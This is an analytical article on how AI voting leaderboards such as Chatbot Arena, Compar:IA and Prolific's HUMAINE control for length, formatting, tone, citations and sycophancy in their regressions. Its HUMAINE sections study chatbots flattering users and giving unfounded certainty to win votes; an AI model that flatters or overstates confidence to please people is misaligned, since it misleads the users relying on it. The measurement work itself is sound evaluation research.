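In August 2024, Chatbot Arena ranked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users considered better. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, suspected that voters were rewarding long and heavily formatted answers. It added length and formatting as variables in the Bradley–Terry regression behind the ranking, a method it called style control. Other voting sites have since adopted versions of this method, and their votes provide much of the evidence on surface features.

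### How style control works

Style control starts by counting four things in each answer: its tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model writes), its headings, its passages in bold and its lists. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the feature contrast is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

(A − B) ÷ (A + B)

An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 has a contrast of (40 − 20) ÷ (40 + 20), or 0.33. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 has a contrast of 0.02, which makes sense because few readers would notice the difference. The division works less well for formatting, because one heading against none gives a contrast of 1, and so do twenty headings against none.

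The analyst then divides each contrast by its SD and fits one regression that estimates the effects of all four contrasts along with the models' strengths. A model's style-controlled score is its strength in this regression. On the usual rating scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Under LMSYS's estimated length coefficient, controlling for length would lower the score of a model whose answers are typically one SD longer than its opponents' by about 43 points.

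The immediate forerunner was AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers. Dubois and colleagues published a length-controlled version earlier in 2024, also using a regression. It divides the difference in length by its standard deviation (SD) and applies the tanh function, which flattens out for large values. A lead of one SD counts as 0.76 and a lead of three SDs as 0.995, so an extremely long answer gains little over a very long one. But twenty extra tokens count the same whether the two answers are short or long. Arena divides the difference by the sum of the two lengths, so the same twenty tokens count for more when the answers are short.

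### What moved in Arena's ranking

Length had the largest effect. With all four features in the regression, an answer one standard deviation ahead in length had 1.28 times the odds of winning. The odds ratios for lists, headings and bold text were only 1.03, 1.02 and 1.02. When LMSYS left length out, the ratio for lists was 1.12, so controlling for length removes most of the apparent advantage of lists.

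Some models moved a long way. Several can share a rank in this table:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from the control for formatting than from the control for length, even though length has a much larger coefficient. The size of a model's correction also depends on how much its answers differ from its opponents' answers, and Claude 3 Opus probably used very little formatting. Llama 3.1 405B ranked sixth overall both before and after the controls were applied, although LMSYS wrote that it rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Llama rose from fourth to third, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first and GPT-4o-mini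 fell from fourth to eleventh.

LMSYS stressed that its analysis was observational. A model that explains its reasoning step by step on a hard question writes a longer answer and is more likely to be correct. Even if voters reward the correct answer, the regression attributes part of the win to length. LMSYS hoped to resolve this with randomised trials.

### What Arena controls for now

According to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

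In 2025 Arena also tested whether voters reward a cheerful tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) added the number of emoji and a tone label to the regression. A language model rated the tone of each chatbot's side of a conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had customised that version of Llama for human preference, according to an Arena statement that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced.

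Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them. These win rates do not control for model strength. Arena planned to add the control to all its categories, but its public dataset only separates rankings with style control from those without it.

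Arena changed its regression again in May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Since March, it had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly drawn models. In the new votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term to the regression for each tendency. The correction for screen position is much easier to defend than style control, because being on the left doesn't make an answer better.

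### How stable the coefficients are

Huang and colleagues applied Arena's four contrasts to votes from an experiment in autumn 2026. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people at a conference and online compared the results. The agents then received the votes on their own chatbots and trained new versions, which people compared in a second round. The odds ratios per SD, with 95% intervals, were:

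| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.28 | 1.18 (0.96 to 1.45) | 1.48 (1.27 to 1.75) |
| Lists | 1.03 | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.62) | 1.25 (1.07 to 1.44) |
| Headings | 1.02 | 0.99 (0.83 to 1.19) | 1.12 (0.98 to 1.29) |
| Bold text | 1.02 | 1.25 (1.03 to 1.56) | 0.99 (0.85 to 1.18) |

(RSI Arena counts individual list items.)

Bold text appeared to have a large effect in the first round and none in the second. This difference probably reflects imprecise estimates rather than a sudden change in taste. The rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, and long answers tend to have more of every kind of formatting, so it is hard for the regression to separate the effect of each feature. The combined estimate is steadier. An answer one SD ahead on all four features had 1.97 times the odds of winning in the first round and 2.07 times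 in the second.

The same figure for Arena in 2024 is 1.38. Part of the gap may come from the models. One of the ten chatbots in the first round wrote a median of 61 tokens per answer, and such large contrasts in length make one SD a bigger difference. In that round the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, ranging from 57% when the two lengths were similar to 81% when one answer was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

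### Compar:IA: the effect of controlling for the model

Compar:IA is a voting site run by the French government, open to the public since October 2024. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, preprint, 30 September 2026) analyses 137,293 decisive votes cast there on French-language conversations and estimates ratings for the 116 models with at least 100 votes. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA.

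In 11% of the conversations, the user kept chatting after voting. Text written later could not have influenced the vote, so Zilinskas and colleagues reconstructed the text on the screen when the user voted and measured only that. They also removed hidden reasoning, the working notes some models write before an answer, wherever it was labeled in the data.

Zilinskas and colleagues then measured thirteen features: five kinds of formatting, length, and seven properties of the language, including vocabulary variety. The simplest measure of variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, but this ratio falls as an answer gets longer because common words repeat. The researchers therefore also calculated the ratio within a moving window of 50 words and averaged the results, which gives a measure almost unrelated to length.

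They report each result as a percentage change in the odds of winning per SD, so +11.0% means an odds ratio of 1.11. With all the features in the regression, they compared the estimates with and without a control for model strength:

| Feature | Without model control | With model control | Share of the log-odds that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +29.1% | +11.0% | 59% |
| Vocabulary variety | +32.3% | +16.8% | 45% |
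| Sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% | 89% |

The last column compares the natural logarithms of the odds ratios. For bold text, the logarithm falls 59%, from 0.255 without the control to 0.104 with it.

The pooled estimate for sentence length is misleading. Models that win often on Compar:IA tend to write longer sentences, but longer sentences make almost no difference once the regression accounts for the models. A developer who relied on the pooled estimate might train a chatbot to write longer sentences and gain nothing. The estimates for bold text and vocabulary variety are also smaller than the pooled ones, but still clearly positive. In an even match, a lead of one SD raises the chance of winning to 52.6% for bold text and 53.9% for vocabulary variety.

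Random scoring error cannot explain much of these falls, because a computer counts words and bold passages almost perfectly. Noncollapsibility would have raised the estimates. They most likely fell because the stronger models share a house style. The control may also remove some real effects of that style.

Zilinskas and colleagues got similar results when they kept only votes on randomly drawn pairs of models, which ruled out any effect of users choosing the pairs. In those votes, the estimates were +12.4% for bold text and +16.0% for vocabulary variety. However, the data do not identify users. If some people voted many times, the votes are not independent and the confidence intervals are too narrow.

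An overall estimate can also hide differences between tasks. In a regression with only the formatting features, code blocks had no detectable effect overall, but they raised the odds of winning by 13% for programming requests and lowered them by 6% for writing requests. Bold text was associated with more wins in all fourteen subjects that had enough votes, from education (+15%) to politics (+64%). Among task types, bold text seemed to hurt only in translation, and that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The estimates by task are rough because the requests were sorted with a simple keyword list, which left about a third unclassified.

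### Why correlated features are hard to separate

All the estimates in the next table control for the model. They differ only in which other features the regression includes:

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
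| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

(The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes, because the language measures were missing for some answers. This makes little difference: on the smaller set, the middle figure for bold text is +20.4%.)

Suppose that bold text and length each add 0.10 to the log-odds per SD, and that their contrasts have a correlation of 0.6. An answer one SD ahead in bold text will then be 0.6 SD ahead in length on average. A regression with bold text alone includes that part of length's effect in its estimate for bold text, which comes to roughly 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.16. A regression with both features recovers 0.10 for each on average, but the standard errors are larger, by a factor of 1.25 at a correlation of 0.6 and 3.2 at a correlation of 0.95. If the two contrasts were perfectly correlated, any two coefficients that add up to 0.20 would fit the votes equally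 well.

Compar:IA has more than 127,000 votes, so most of the intervals are narrow and statistical uncertainty is no longer the main problem. The estimates are still hard to interpret because nobody knows whether the list of features is complete. The estimated effect of bold text fell from +27.0% to +11.0% as Zilinskas and colleagues added features that tend to accompany it. It might fall again if they could also measure how well an answer is organised.

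The full regression's estimate for length, +8.3%, could be far too low as a measure of length's effect, so it may not contradict Arena's finding that length dominates. The regression also includes the simple ratio of different words to total words, with an estimate of −26.3%. Longer answers almost automatically have lower ratios, so part of the reward for length shows up as a penalty for a high ratio, and neither estimate is meaningful alone. If an answer is one SD longer and its ratio is one SD lower as a result, its odds of winning rise by 47%.

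Arena's coefficients also use a different unit from Compar:IA's. Arena divides the difference between two responses' feature counts by their sum, while Compar:IA uses the plain difference. One heading against none is therefore the largest possible contrast on Arena's scale but a small one on Compar:IA's. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that the two sets of numbers are not comparable. Across the studies, however, the reward for any single surface feature shrinks when the regression includes the other surface features.

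### One turn or several

Compar:IA records how many messages the user sent before voting. About 89% of the votes came after a single message. In the full regression, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% in these conversations but by only 3.1% in longer ones. The effect of headings fell from +8.6% to +3.5%. The effects of length (+10.9% to +7.7%) and vocabulary variety (+16.2% to +13.7%) changed much less, and these two changes were not statistically significant.

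Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headings help most when voters have little other evidence. After several turns, a voter has also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. The idea comes from research on teaching materials, where visual cues direct attention to what matters, but they note that this research does not predict the pattern they found. A review of 103 studies tested whether such cues help people less when they already know the subject, and found no difference.

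People also choose whether to continue a conversation. Those who do may have harder problems or care more about the answer, and they might ignore bold text from the first turn. The study's measure of bold text could also contribute. It counts bold passages across all turns, so a lead of ten passages is spread over more text in a longer conversation and is less noticeable. But length is also totaled across turns, and its effect barely changed, so the measure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

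### Does style control remove bias or quality?

Voters may reward formatting and length regardless of what an answer says, in which case style control removes a bias. But clear structure and completeness may also be part of what makes an answer good, and style control would then take away credit that a model deserved. Presentation is a confounder under the first interpretation and a mediator under the second, and the same votes are compatible with both.

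The method makes the second possibility more serious. The style coefficients come mostly from variation within pairs of models, such as votes in which a model wrote more than it usually does. Arena then uses those coefficients to correct for lasting differences between models. If a model's longer answers win because they leave less out, the length coefficient includes some of the value of completeness. The correction then subtracts that value from every model that usually writes long answers, whether they are complete or padded.

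Several findings fit the idea that voters want completeness more than sheer length. On Compar:IA, one SD of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% when both answers were fairly short, but by only 6.3% when both were already long. A simple preference for long answers would not explain this drop. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web, collected in a separate section of Chatbot Arena. The odds ratio for length was 1.40 overall but only 1.17 when users wanted to look up a fact, where a short answer is often complete. Prolific's HUMAINE analysis, which used paid participants, had a contrary result on length.

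The best evidence of a bias concerns citations, because Miroyan and colleagues checked whether they supported the claims they were attached to. Answers with more citations won more often, with an odds ratio of 1.23 per standard deviation. In about 800 conversations, a language model compared each cited page with the claim. The odds ratio was 1.33 for supporting citations and 1.31 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Voters seem to have rewarded citations without checking them.

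This result has weaknesses. If the language model often mistook supporting pages for irrelevant ones, the two estimates would come out similar even if voters could tell the difference. Answers with many citations may also be better researched in unmeasured ways, and Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. The type of source also mattered somewhat to voters. Given the same number of citations, citing Wikipedia lowered the odds of winning by about 7% per SD, while citing technical sites raised them by about 8%. After looking at losing answers that cited Wikipedia, the researchers suggest that its articles are often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events. Still, an irrelevant citation doesn't help the reader, so it is hard to see how answer quality would explain the votes it wins.

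It is harder to decide whether a voting site should control for loading time. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data for AI, describes a site that controls for it along with length and formatting. Users preferred slower answers. Scale AI suspects that people take a longer wait as a sign of more thorough work, but says that an unmeasured confounder could also be responsible. Controlling for loading time moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before it answers from second place to seventh. That version is slow because it does extra reasoning, and if the reasoning improves its answers, the control penalises it for the improvement. The control otherwise seems reasonable, since nobody wants to wait for its own sake.

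Whether a ranking controls for style can decide which model comes first. In RSI Arena's second round, people compared NVIDIA's own chatbot with the one trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 65 extra votes. NVIDIA's won 39 and lost 18, and the other 8 had no winner. Without style control, NVIDIA's chatbot leads by 93 points. With style control, it trails by 7, which is effectively a tie. These ratings exclude votes on answers that used web search, including some of the 65. NVIDIA's chatbot is the better one if the question is which people would rather use as it is. The style-controlled rating estimates which they would choose if both wrote at the same length and with the same formatting.

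### Agreement with benchmarks

LMSYS expected that style control would make a model's score "more reflective of the model's intrinsic ability". If so, the style-controlled ranking should agree better with tests that do not depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated:

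| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Formatting controlled | All thirteen features controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

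The ranking with formatting controlled agreed slightly less well with every benchmark than the raw ranking did. None of these differences was decisive, since all seven 95% intervals included zero or, for FrontierMath, ended exactly there. The consistent direction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmarks cover overlapping sets of models and the same two rankings are compared each time, so a few models could produce the whole pattern. In RSI Arena, which had only ten models, the correlation between benchmark results and human ratings was also slightly lower with style control (0.72) than without it (0.73).

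Even a clear result would not settle the dispute, because most benchmarks score only whether the final answer is correct. They don't measure whether headings make an explanation easier to follow, so a ranking could agree less with benchmarks and still be a better guide to which chatbot is useful. The comparison does undermine the claim that style control brings the ranking closer to capability. Formatting control did bring Compar:IA slightly closer to Arena's rankings, but those also come from votes, and again no difference was decisive.

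The benchmarks also leave out the models that style control moves furthest. Compar:IA applies style control by default, but visitors can switch it off. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the controlled ranking more believable, but they would be judging it by other rankings and by reputation. Neither model appears in the comparison with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest of the seven benchmarks.

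Controlling for formatting can move a model many places in the ranking because many models have similar ratings. In Zilinskas and colleagues' data, the raw and formatting-controlled ratings correlate at 0.985 and predict different winners in only 5.3% of votes, yet one model fell 24 places. Controlling for all thirteen features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and stating what the adjustment removes. The gap between a model's two positions shows how much its rank depends on presentation, without implying that either position is the true one. They also call for experiments that vary the formatting but not the words, because analyzing ordinary votes further cannot show whether voters respond to bold text itself or to the better answers that tend to contain it.

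## A paid panel: substance, engagement, grounding and flattery in HUMAINE

The evidence from open voting sites is mostly about surface features, because a program can count the headings in an answer but can't tell whether the answer solved the user's problem. For HUMAINE, Prolific also had a language model score the conversations for substance, engagement, grounding and sycophancy. Prolific pays its voters, who talk to both models for several turns before they choose. According to the company's June 2026 report, voters reward substance more than flattery, and longer answers do not win more often. The first result is fairly convincing, but some of the company's explanations don't fit the numbers well.

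### How the panel works

Petrova and colleagues recruited people from 22 groups in the UK and the US, defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and paid them £9 an hour. Participants chose a topic and typed into a single box, which sent each message to two anonymous models. Both replies appeared side by side as the models wrote them. After at least three turns, participants named a winner or a tie on four aspects of the conversation and then overall. The median conversation had six turns, and the task took about 15 minutes. Another language model checked for one-word or copied messages, and the team removed anyone who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

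People asked for information in 71.5% of conversations, personal advice in 10.5%, and technical assistance in only 2.4%. In *HUMAINE*, its launch post for the project, Prolific argues that sites where anyone can vote probably attract too many technically minded users.

Sending the same messages to both models keeps the comparison controlled, but it can make one model look confused when the other leads the conversation. Suppose one model asks the baker whether the dough is bubbly or dense, and the baker replies "dense". The other model receives the same one-word message, although it never asked the question. Some of the apparent reward for engagement could come from this effect.

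Prolific pairs models using an algorithm based on TrueSkill, which estimates each model's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. The algorithm runs separately in each of the 22 groups and favours matchups whose outcome is hard to predict, mostly between models of similar skill. This leaves less room for model strength to distort a pooled odds ratio. It probably also makes differences in substance smaller than they would be under random pairing, which lowers the odds ratio per SD.

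### The reviewed paper and the June report

HUMAINE's basic design has passed peer review, but its odds ratios have not. The paper by Petrova and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, ranks 28 models and compares their standing among different groups of voters. The scoring prompt that Petrova and colleagues published covers task complexity, goal achievement, user satisfaction and user engagement, but has no scale for sycophancy, grounding or verbosity. The odds ratios for those three features come only from the company's June report, which covers 51 models and fourteen scored features but doesn't include the scoring instructions.

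By June, Prolific had classified 116,536 conversations, or about 58,000 comparisons at two conversations each. Of those comparisons, 50,769 were decisive. The odds ratios are based on the 49,383 decisive votes with feature scores.

The number of people who voted is less clear. The paper gives 23,404 participants and the June report 23,707, although the number of comparisons had more than doubled. Between the two, Prolific's *Product Updates* mentions nearly 27,000 evaluators. The paper may have counted people again each time they took part, since an earlier abstract by Petrova and colleagues gives 21,352 participants and the launch post gives 21,352 votes. On the June figures, each person cast about two decisive votes, so confidence intervals that treat all the votes as independent would be slightly too narrow.

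According to Petrova and colleagues, the "complete dataset" is public. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), an independent study that used it, describes records of the two models, the winner and the voter's age, country, ethnicity and politics. But Prolific withholds the conversations to prevent developers from tuning models to them, so outsiders can re-estimate the models' strengths but cannot rescore the answers for flattery or count their words. Petrova and colleagues also list structured metadata about the conversations as part of the dataset, which might allow a check on substance for the earlier votes.

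The June report gives no regression formula either. It says only that the within-model figures add "a Bradley–Terry model strength control". That could mean fitting the strengths together with the feature or using the two-step method, which pulls a feature's odds ratio towards 1. The report also doesn't state whether the features share one regression. They probably have separate ones, because the report gives some results a second time "net of substance".

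### The odds ratios

Prolific reports these odds ratios per SD of the feature contrast:

| Feature | Pooled | Within-model | Within-model, net of substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (goal achievement) | 1.49 | 1.28 | – |
| Engagement | not given | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| Grounding | not given | 1.21 | 1.17 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | unchanged |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 | not given |
| Better calibration | not given | 0.91 | not given |

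(The report lists the figure for calibration with the within-model results but doesn't label it. It also gives the within-model figure for sycophancy as 1.13 in one place.)

In an otherwise even match, a one-SD lead in engagement raises the chance of winning to 56.7%, and a one-SD lead in grounding raises it to 54.8%. These effects are about as modest as those of substance and sycophancy. The order of the features is informative only if their scores are about equally reliable, which still has to be shown.

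Prolific calls substance "the biggest honest lever", but engagement has a higher odds ratio, 1.31 against 1.28. The claim holds for the table where it appears, which covers only substance, sycophancy and verbosity. The difference is also small. Prolific gives a 95% interval only for sycophancy (1.10 to 1.15), but the other estimates use the same votes and are probably about as precise. If so, the data don't clearly show which of the two matters more, though they do show that engagement deserves as much attention as substance.

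One comparison between models is consistent with this. Prolific found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, scored highly for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but ranked in the bottom half for preference. The company's explanation is that they come across as careful and clinical and don't engage enough. But the ranking could also reflect other traits these models share, such as slow replies. Participants watched the replies arrive, and some complained about a model that was "VERY slow". The features come from the text of the conversations, so they probably don't capture waiting time.

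All the odds ratios are averages over the panel, and the June report doesn't break them down by group. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank shifted by an average of 2.8 places between age groups and the whole panel, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. In June, Prolific reported that substance-heavy models such as DeepSeek's ranked three or four places higher in the US, while more style-focused models did better in the UK. It also found that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. These findings are compatible because tiny differences between individuals add up over thousands of votes and can move a model several places when models' scores are close. The odds ratio for substance could therefore differ somewhat between the two countries even if demographics are little help in predicting any one vote.

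### What makes a feature a distractor

Prolific divides the features that win votes into components of quality and "distractors". A distractor must win votes within models, and the votes it wins must be unrelated to substance. To meet the second condition, the feature must have almost no correlation with goal achievement, and its effect must remain when the regression controls for goal achievement.

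Sycophancy meets these conditions. Its correlation with substance is 0.04, and its odds ratio doesn't change with the control. But with such a low correlation, the control could hardly have changed the odds ratio, so the second result adds little evidence to the first. As in the example of bold text and length, leaving a correlated feature out of the regression adds roughly the correlation times that feature's effect to the remaining feature's coefficient. For sycophancy this is 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.01 on the log-odds scale, which would move an odds ratio of 1.13 only to about 1.12.

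Engagement and grounding also win votes within models, and their effects remain after the control. Prolific takes this as a sign that they add to quality independently of substance. It therefore interprets the same test result as pollution for one feature and as quality for two others, and only the features' correlation with substance can distinguish the two cases.

The June report doesn't give that correlation for engagement or grounding, but the odds ratios allow a rough estimate. Controlling for substance lowers the log-odds for engagement from 0.270 to 0.207, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5, allowing for rounding. For grounding, the log-odds fall from 0.191 to 0.157, which implies a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2, not very far from the 0.04 for sycophancy. Goal achievement is also a poor measure to test against, because its scores are bunched near the top of the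 scale, and such scores tend to have low correlations with everything.

Treating grounding as quality and flattery as a distractor therefore rests mostly on judgement. The judgement is sensible, because advice that takes the baker's cold kitchen into account is more useful than general advice, and praise for a method that produced a flat loaf isn't useful. But the rule by itself would also class a good joke in a casual conversation as a distractor if the joke won votes without helping the user achieve a goal.

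The result for confidence is harder to interpret. An answer one SD better calibrated, meaning that its certainty better matched the evidence, had 0.91 times the odds of winning. Prolific concludes that voters reward unfounded certainty. But it also suggests that close votes may depend on whether an answer committed to a recommendation instead of hedging, and a person who needs to decide something has good reason to want a recommendation. If the baker prefers "give it eight hours" to a careful list of possibilities, the baker may be choosing usable advice despite its overconfidence. The report gives no correlation between calibration and substance, so readers can't apply its own rule here.

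### Where the 60% comes from

The pooled odds ratio for sycophancy is 1.33 and the within-model one is 1.12. Prolific describes about 60% of the pooled effect as "a between-model artefact". The calculation uses natural logarithms:

- ln 1.33 = 0.285
- ln 1.12 = 0.113
- (0.285 − 0.113) ÷ 0.285 = 0.60

The same calculation for the other two features gives:

| Feature | Pooled log-odds | Within-model log-odds | Amount removed | Share removed |
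|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 0.399 | 0.247 | 0.152 | 38% |
| Sycophancy | 0.285 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 60% |
| Verbosity | −0.062 | −0.041 | −0.021 | 34% |

The control reduces the substance and sycophancy effects by almost the same amount, about 0.16. It removes a larger share of the sycophancy effect mainly because that effect was smaller to begin with. Prolific writes that substance "survives" the control and that most of the sycophancy effect is an artefact, but it would be equally fair to say that both effects shrink and both survive.

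The control strengthens the company's main claim about substance and sycophancy. The effect of substance is 1.4 times that of sycophancy in the pooled votes and 2.2 times within models. The 60% figure is less certain than it looks, because the interval for the within-model odds ratio alone gives a range of about 51% to 67%, which doesn't include uncertainty in the pooled estimate or the scoring.

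"Artefact" is also a strong word for this difference, because random scoring error and the two-step method could both lower the within-model figure even if differences between models contributed nothing to the pooled effect.

### An apparent conflict over which models flatter

Prolific blames the inflated pooled figure on "weak models that happen to be sycophantic". This seems backwards. As in the Oak and Pine example, pooling exaggerates the reward for flattery when the stronger model flatters more, not when the weaker one does.

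The pooled log-odds (0.285) approximately equal the within-model log-odds (0.113) plus the average strength advantage of the model whose answer is one SD more flattering. That advantage would have to be about 0.172, which corresponds to winning 54.3% of otherwise even matches, or a 30-point lead on Arena's rating scale. If the more flattering model had instead been weaker by the same amount, the pooled odds ratio would have been about 0.94, and flattery would have seemed to lose votes.

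The June report also states that models which lean on flattery rank near the bottom and that the best models avoid it, so a single careless phrase doesn't explain the apparent conflict with the odds ratios. Several things could reconcile these statements with the ratios.

The pairing of models is one of them. Suppose two strong models flatter little and two weak ones flatter a lot. TrueSkill mostly pairs strong models with strong ones and weak with weak. If the slightly better model in each pair is also slightly more flattering, the pooled votes will exaggerate the reward for flattery. The report's odds ratios and its description of the ranking would then be correct, but its explanation of the 60% would be wrong.

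Model strength could account for the whole fall from 1.33 to 1.12 only if strength differences between paired models correlated fairly strongly with the flattery contrast. The correlation would have to be about 0.34 if the strength differences had an SD of 0.5, which corresponds to a favourite that wins 62% of the time, and higher if the models were more closely matched. Adaptive pairing is meant to keep opponents close, so strength probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

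Scoring error could account for much of the fall in the odds ratio, even if strong and weak models flattered equally. If the sycophancy scores had an overall reliability of 0.6, and scores for two answers from the same model correlated at 0.47, the formula used for sibling studies would give a reliability within models of only about 0.24. A pooled odds ratio of 1.33 would then fall to 1.12 within models. The true odds ratio for the same difference in flattery would be about 1.6, so both published figures would understate the reward. These values were chosen to produce the whole fall, and less extreme ones would explain part of it.

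The two-step method, if Prolific used it, would lower the within-model figure further.

"Weak" might also refer to a model's abilities rather than its win rate. A model could be poor at reasoning and still popular because it is pleasant to talk to. This reading would fit the odds ratios and the low ranks of the reasoning models, but not the statement that flattering models are near the bottom of the preference ranking.

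The results for at least one prominent model fit the odds ratios better than they fit the explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 28 models in the paper and was still fifth of 51 in June, but it drops to tenth when Prolific removes the effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence.

Prolific could settle most of this by publishing the regression formula and each model's average sycophancy score next to its strength. The June report doesn't address the conflict, and Prolific's *Leaderboards* page lists rankings for general preference, alignment and health but no follow-up on flattery. For now, the two odds ratios support at most the claim that flattery wins some votes within models. They do not show that weak models inflated the pooled figure, and 1.12 may well be too low.

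### Taste wins and cheap wins

Prolific also sorts individual votes. In a "taste win", the more effective answer wins without being longer or more flattering. In a "cheap win", the winner is less effective but more verbose or more flattering. There were 2.49 taste wins for every cheap win, with a 95% interval of 2.39 to 2.60. The company's headline that the crowd rewards substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1 comes from this ratio.

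The headline appears to describe only a minority of votes. This is an inference, because the report doesn't give totals for taste wins and cheap wins. The share of contests decided on surface features rose from 6.6% in mid-2025 towards 9% in 2026, while the lead of taste wins over cheap wins fell from about 10 percentage points to about 6. If the contests decided on surface features are the cheap wins, taste wins made up about 17% of votes at first and 15% later, and the two classes together made up a little under a quarter.

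Second, the width of a confidence interval depends on the number of cases. If the votes were independent, an interval of 2.39 to 2.60 would result from about 3,000 cheap wins and 7,600 taste wins, which together are 21% of the 49,383 votes. Both estimates suggest that more than three quarters of votes belong to neither class. These would include votes in which the two answers were equally effective and votes in which the better answer was also the more flattering one.

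A ratio of 2.49 is also hard to interpret because nobody knows what ratio indifferent voters would produce. Suppose that, among pairs in which one answer is more effective, the two answers are level on length and flattery in 60%, the more effective answer has more of these features in 20%, and the less effective answer has more in the other 20%. If people voted by tossing a coin, the more effective answer would win without an advantage in length or flattery in 40% of these pairs, which is half of the first and third groups combined. The less effective answer would win with such an advantage in 10%, which is half of the third group. The ratio between these two kinds of win would be 4 to 1, even though voters had no preference for substance.

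If the answers instead always differ in both length and flattery, and each difference is equally likely to favour either side, the more effective answer is shorter and less flattering in only a quarter of pairs. Random voting would then produce one taste win for every three cheap wins, and 2.49 to 1 would be well above chance. The result depends on how large a difference must be to count, and the report doesn't give that threshold.

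The results on verbosity also make the label "cheap" doubtful. According to the same report, verbose answers win slightly less often than others, so when a verbose but less effective answer wins, its length is unlikely to be the reason. It may have been more engaging, or the voter may have noticed something the scoring model did not detect.

The odds ratios are better evidence than the 2.49 figure because they use every scored vote and adjust for model strength. They support a weaker version of the headline claim, that a typical difference in substance changes the log-odds of winning about twice as much as a typical difference in flattery.

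The change over time may be more informative than the ratio itself, since the same definitions presumably apply throughout. In the figures above, taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by about 2.5 to 1 in mid-2025 and by about 1.7 to 1 in 2026. Prolific's explanation is that the leading models are becoming more alike in substance, so more votes depend on the remaining differences. It doesn't attribute the change to models becoming more flattering.

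### The taste board

The "taste board" is Prolific's ranking of models after it removes the effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence. It works like Arena's style control, with scored features in place of token and heading counts. The company calls it experimental. It correlates with the ordinary ranking at 0.99, and the first four places are the same. The other changes in the top ten are:

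| Model | Ordinary rank | Taste rank |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 beta | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 chat | 10 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |

If the correlation of 0.99 is a rank correlation over 51 models, it still allows a typical shift of about two places, and a few models could move much further.

The corrections are small, which explains the high correlation more simply than Prolific's account that flattering models were already near the bottom. At an odds ratio of 1.12, a model whose answers are on average one SD more flattering than its opponents' loses only about 20 rating points. The comparable correction for length in LMSYS's 2024 analysis was 43 points. Few models will differ from their opponents by a whole SD on average, so most flattery corrections will be smaller than 20 points. The two rankings would therefore agree closely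 whether the flattering models were at the top or the bottom.

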